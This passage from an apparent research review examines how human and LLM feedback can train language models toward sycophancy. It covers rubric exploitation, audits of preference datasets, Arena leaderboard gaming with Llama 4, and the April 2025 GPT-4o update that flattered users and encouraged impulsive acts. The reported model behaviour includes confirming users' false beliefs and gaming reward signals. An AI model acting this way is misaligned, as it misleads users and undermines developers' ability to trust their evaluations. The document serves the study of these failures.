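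These results seem to conflict with *JudgmentBench*, where length hardly affected the lawyers' rubric scores. However, the documents the lawyers scored did not come from a policy optimised against their rubrics.

The evidence is limited because all the judges in this comparison were LLMs, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting. But LLM judges often favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more convincing. It would be useful to add more criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material, and test whether accuracy still falls.

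*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy cannot adapt to one fixed list. This method can't add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its answers, and measure how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. When this likelihood stops catching up with the likelihood given the rubric, the policy has probably stopped learning anything useful from the rubric. Within each of their four runs, the measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97.

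### Rubrics that reward agreement

A rubric can also encourage sycophancy directly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, started with 3,602 values that appear in real conversations with AI. They selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite.

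The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics required it. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The supportiveness rubric penalised answers that challenged the user's position.

The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often each copy agreed with users when it should have corrected, questioned or qualified what they said. Another LLM graded the answers, and its grades matched those of the majority of human graders on 92% of the 299 answers checked.

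| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

The average gap between the paired rubrics was 2.95 percentage points. It was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. Emphasising a value added about 2 points compared with the neutral rubric. The gap grew steadily, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. Training stopped there, so longer training might have widened the gap further.

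This is good evidence that wording in a rubric can make a policy more sycophantic, but not that rubrics usually do. The experiment used one small model and values selected to produce the effect. Emphasising each of 20 randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Emphasising the opposite value lowered agreement slightly below the neutral level, so a developer could also use a rubric to reduce sycophancy.

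### Time, expertise and auditing

Written feedback usually takes longer than a choice. In one test by Saunders and colleagues, labelers spent about 6 minutes listing the faults of a short summary, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took more than twice as long to score a document with a rubric as to compare two. Writing a good rubric or critique also takes expertise. An LLM judge can cheaply apply a finished rubric to any number of answers, but each critique needs a knowledgeable person. McAleese and colleagues found that some of their contractors, though experienced programmers, didn't know the software libraries well enough to spot the bugs.

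Written critiques let a developer inspect an annotator's reasons. For example, if an annotator who believes that antibiotics cure flu writes that response B "correctly recommends antibiotics", a reviewer with medical knowledge can see the error and correct it. If the annotator had only recorded a choice of B, the mistake would look like every other choice in the dataset.

A rubric is easier still to audit, because someone can read it before training begins. A reviewer could have deleted the social harmony rubric's line about avoiding corrections, or noticed that Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and science rubrics gave little weight to accuracy. Reading the text won't reveal a fault that the annotator overlooked, but developers can plant known errors in some of the answers, as both OpenAI studies did, and count how many the annotators find.

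## Sycophancy in preference datasets, leaderboards and thumbs buttons

A reviewer can check a critique, but can't check a choice or click made without an explanation in the same way. Researchers can still look for patterns across thousands of choices and clicks, such as whether the chosen answers agree with the user more often than the rejected ones.

### Anthropic's pairwise data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out an early audit of this kind. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF in which crowd workers picked the more helpful answer. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, assertive, well written or in agreement with the user. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning:

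P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α1φ1 + α2φ2 + … + α23φ23)))

Here φ1 is 1 if A has more of the first feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are similar, and α1 is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, except that it uses a weighted sum of visible differences instead of the gap between two hidden scores.

The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

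The regression doesn't separate sycophancy from ordinary helpfulness. GPT-4 identified which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so giving a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as agreement.

An experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply: a brief correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that confirmed the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, scored the persuasive false answer above the brief correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers did not hold the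 false beliefs themselves and could not look anything up.

The 95% figure is partly due to the polish of the false answers. A reward model had picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, while people had written the brief corrections by hand. The flu example has a similar contrast between the short, correct answer A and the long, confident answer B.

Best-of-N selection with the Claude 2 reward model, using up to 32 candidates, made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model made them more likely to do so. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, and Yang and colleagues later found the same in other models.

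### Deserved and undeserved agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose rubric experiments we described in the previous section, also audited three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a Meta dataset in which annotators pick the best of four answers. An LLM grader first assessed whether the user's claims were valid, then scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly endorses what the user said). For Community Alignment, the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

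| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin (first row minus third) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |

Without ties, HH-RLHF and Arena both come to 59%, close to the 60% in the earlier example of a flattering tone. Ties also explain part of Community Alignment's small margin. If only 40% of its pairs had tied, as in HH-RLHF, the same lean would have produced a margin of about 3 points.

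Much of this agreement was justified. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 on Arena. A judge should prefer an answer that accepts a true statement to one that disputes it. The grader also flagged inappropriate agreement, the measure used in the rubric experiments. Chosen answers received this flag only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 on Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

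Averages this small can hide larger effects. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a user's insistence that a cruel act was justified, the margin was +23.4 points on Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These figures are rough because each is known only to rest on more than 100 comparisons, and with 100, chance could move a margin by about 13 points either way. The three LLM graders often disagreed about which of two answers was more agreeable (kappa between 0.29 and 0.41), but all three found a positive overall margin in every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment.

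Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a dataset full of valid claims may learn to score agreement highly in general, even if the agreement in that dataset was deserved.

### Why the four-way data do not vindicate lists

HH-RLHF and Arena both used pairs, but they differed by 20 points on invalid moral claims. As the stakes for the user rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Something other than the number of answers must have caused these differences, and it could also have caused Community Alignment's low margin. That low margin therefore doesn't show that people resist flattery better when they choose from four answers.

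Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment for an unusual purpose, to record how people's values differ (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). They had found that chatbots' answers to one prompt tend to express similar values. When models wrote four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Someone who wants a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" can't express that preference if all four answers are secular.

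The researchers therefore prompted one model to write several answers at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the figure to 60%.

1. The conversation began with a prompt from the researchers or from the annotator. According to *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset paper, the instructions asked annotators to discuss "something important to you or that represents your values".
2. The annotator saw three answers written to differ in values and one ordinary answer from a Llama model.
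3. The annotator picked the best of the four and, for 44% of choices, explained why.
4. The annotator wrote the next message and chose again, for two to four turns in all.

The 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, went through training, and had to pass attention tests.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
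| Who judged | Crowd workers in the role of a user | Visitors to a public website | Trained annotators in five countries |
| Answers in view | Two | Two | Four |
| Conversations with moral or interpersonal claims | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| Conversations with claims about the user's own character | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |

How the answers were written may matter most. A religious and a secular reply to a grieving person differ in values but can be equally supportive, which could explain why 70% of the Community Alignment pairs tied. On Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may win because a better model wrote it.

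Language does not explain the low margin, because it was only 0.7 points in the English conversations. The American annotators' choices give another reason for doubt. When users made invalid factual claims, these annotators favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points, even with four answers in view. That figure is uncertain because its 375 pairs come from just 125 choices. On contested claims about the user's own character, the same group favored the less agreeable answer by 14.2 points.

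Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that annotators chose the single most agreeable of the four answers 5.3% of the time. This low rate may not reflect resistance to flattery, because many sets had no single most agreeable answer. If a fifth of the sets had one, annotators choosing at random would have picked it 5% of the time.

### What Arena's voters rewarded

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is the best-known public use of pairwise comparison. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes and reports the results on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

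In August 2024, the group that then ran the site tried to separate what models wrote from how they presented it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, called *style control*. It adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression, so that part of a win can count towards style instead of the model. For length, the added term is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

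Dividing by the total gives a 20-token gap a lot of weight between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and almost none between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the site standardised these differences in the usual way, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes against an equally strong model's answer. The table shows how some ranks changed.

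| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These changes don't prove that voters liked length for its own sake. Suppose the longer answer contains a useful explanation in 40% of battles and wins 80% of those, while in the other 60% it contains only padding and wins 40%. The longer answer then wins 56% of battles overall (32% plus 24%), even though voters dislike padding. Style control would take credit away from the useful explanations too. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning as something that makes an answer both longer and better.

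### Llama 4 and the limits of style control

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version of one of them, Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard. The version developers could download was different. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles and added the downloadable version, which finished below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

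Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Readers couldn't tell from the label that the scored model was unavailable for download.

Style control accounted for little of the difference. With it on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Either the experimental version was much better at conversation, or it pleased voters in ways that counts of words and headings don't measure.

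Tone is one possibility. In the same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, used an LLM to label the tone of answers on Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because people sometimes ask a chatbot to make fun of them. When the researchers added tone and emoji to the adjustment, experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose.

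The 64% is a raw win rate, so it also reflects differences in length and model quality. In the full regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. A warm tone is also not the same as sycophancy. For the flu request, adjusting for length and tone would reduce B's advantage over A but would not penalize B for being wrong.

### Choosing the version that voters like best

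*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test several versions at once and publish only the best result. This resembles best-of-N selection, with whole models as the candidates and voters in place of the reward model.

A company can gain from this in two ways. The first is luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a difference of this size would be expected by chance. But a company that publishes the higher score still benefits. Among 27 identical models with errors of this size, the highest score would be about 20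 points too high.

The second is that some versions please voters more than others. Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were not unusual, because their margins of error overlapped, and that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for. It objected most strongly to a simulation in the paper, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores themselves. The paper is inconsistent about the simulation's result, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In Arena's analysis, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

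New votes remove the gain from luck but not the gain from pleasing voters, because a version that won by flattering people will keep winning. The operators regard this second gain as legitimate. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Whether it is positive depends on how well the votes track quality, and the audit's 23.4-point margin on invalid moral claims suggests that they don't on some topics.

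Singh and colleagues also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. As its share of the training data rose from 0 to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, not human votes. The experiment shows that a developer can train for this kind of test, but not whether the models learned shortcuts or became more skilled at answering such prompts.

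Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. Arena marks a tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. The policy doesn't include Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, that Arena publish every score. Arena now offers its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control.

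### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Arena's votes affect training only if a developer uses them. OpenAI put users' thumbs ratings directly into the reward for a model that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model's behavior, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

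The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, newer data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

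OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, without calling it sycophantic. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these remarks and released the model.

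### The format, the users, the timing and the weight

A thumbs button differs from a paid annotator's comparison in several ways, and each could have contributed.

Thumbs buttons don't give the user a second answer for comparison. A comparison might have helped, but OpenAI's user trials did not clearly reveal the sycophancy, and they normally include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs and usage figures. OpenAI hasn't broken down the results by measure, so the side-by-side preferences may have been less favourable than the other measures. Arena's voters also see two answers, and they still tended to favour answers that agreed with them.

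The clicks come from the users themselves, who may share the mistake, and only some users click, as with Netflix's thumbs. The Arena audit suggests that the user's attitude also affects votes. Voters leaned against the more agreeable answer by 3.5 points when users made invalid claims and sounded open to correction, but favoured it by 21.8 points when users made valid claims and sounded closed to disagreement.

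Users usually click before they can find out whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has visible consequences, but it may not help when users would have recovered anyway. Most people with the flu recover within a week or two whatever they take, so a user who obtained antibiotics may credit the chatbot with the recovery.

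The weight given to thumbs clicks can decide which answer wins. Suppose the primary signal scores A 1 point above B, and the thumbs signal scores B 0.8 points above A. If thumbs make up 30% of the total reward, A leads by 0.46 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.8). If they make up 60%, the same clicks put B ahead by 0.08. OpenAI's accounts don't give the actual weights.

The two accounts also leave it unclear how new the thumbs signal was. The first describes thumbs data as a regular part of teaching models to behave well, while the second calls it an additional reward signal in this update. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI was apparently using thumbs data as a reward signal for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data differently, for example to select training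 examples.

Memory may have contributed even without feedback. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before each question. This raised GPT-4o's rate of inappropriate agreement from about 28% to 46%. The average increase across 14 models was 7 points, and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed. They designed the questions to invite agreement, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations.

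OpenAI kept using thumbs data, which it called often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Its remedies mostly added other checks: tests for sycophancy before each release, an optional trial phase for volunteers, and a rule that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. That rule gives more weight to testers' written and spoken impressions, which in this case were the only measure that detected the problem.

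### Observation and cause

An audit can tell a developer a lot about a dataset before training, even if it doesn't explain why people chose as they did. Even if agreeable answers won only because better models wrote them, a reward model may learn to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how each dataset treats valid and invalid claims, then reweighting it before training so that the model isn't pushed to agree where correction is needed.

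The three audited datasets differ in the number of answers, the judges, the instructions, the topics and how the answers were written. Three datasets are too few to separate these five possible causes, so we can't use them to predict what would happen under another format. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained no models on these human choices, so the margins don't show how sycophantic a policy would become.

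The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so comparing the model before and after it can't separate their effects. OpenAI could separate them by training three models from the same starting point: one with the whole update, one with everything except the thumbs signal, and one with the thumbs replaced by side-by-side choices from the same users, at the same weight. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of adding the thumbs signal, and comparing the first and third would measure the effect of the feedback format.

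Arena could easily run its own experiment, since it already chooses at random which models each visitor sees. Using the same prompts, it could show some visitors one answer with thumbs buttons and others two answers with a vote. Both groups should see some answers that confirm a false belief. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would also show whether style control removes a bias or penalises thorough answers.
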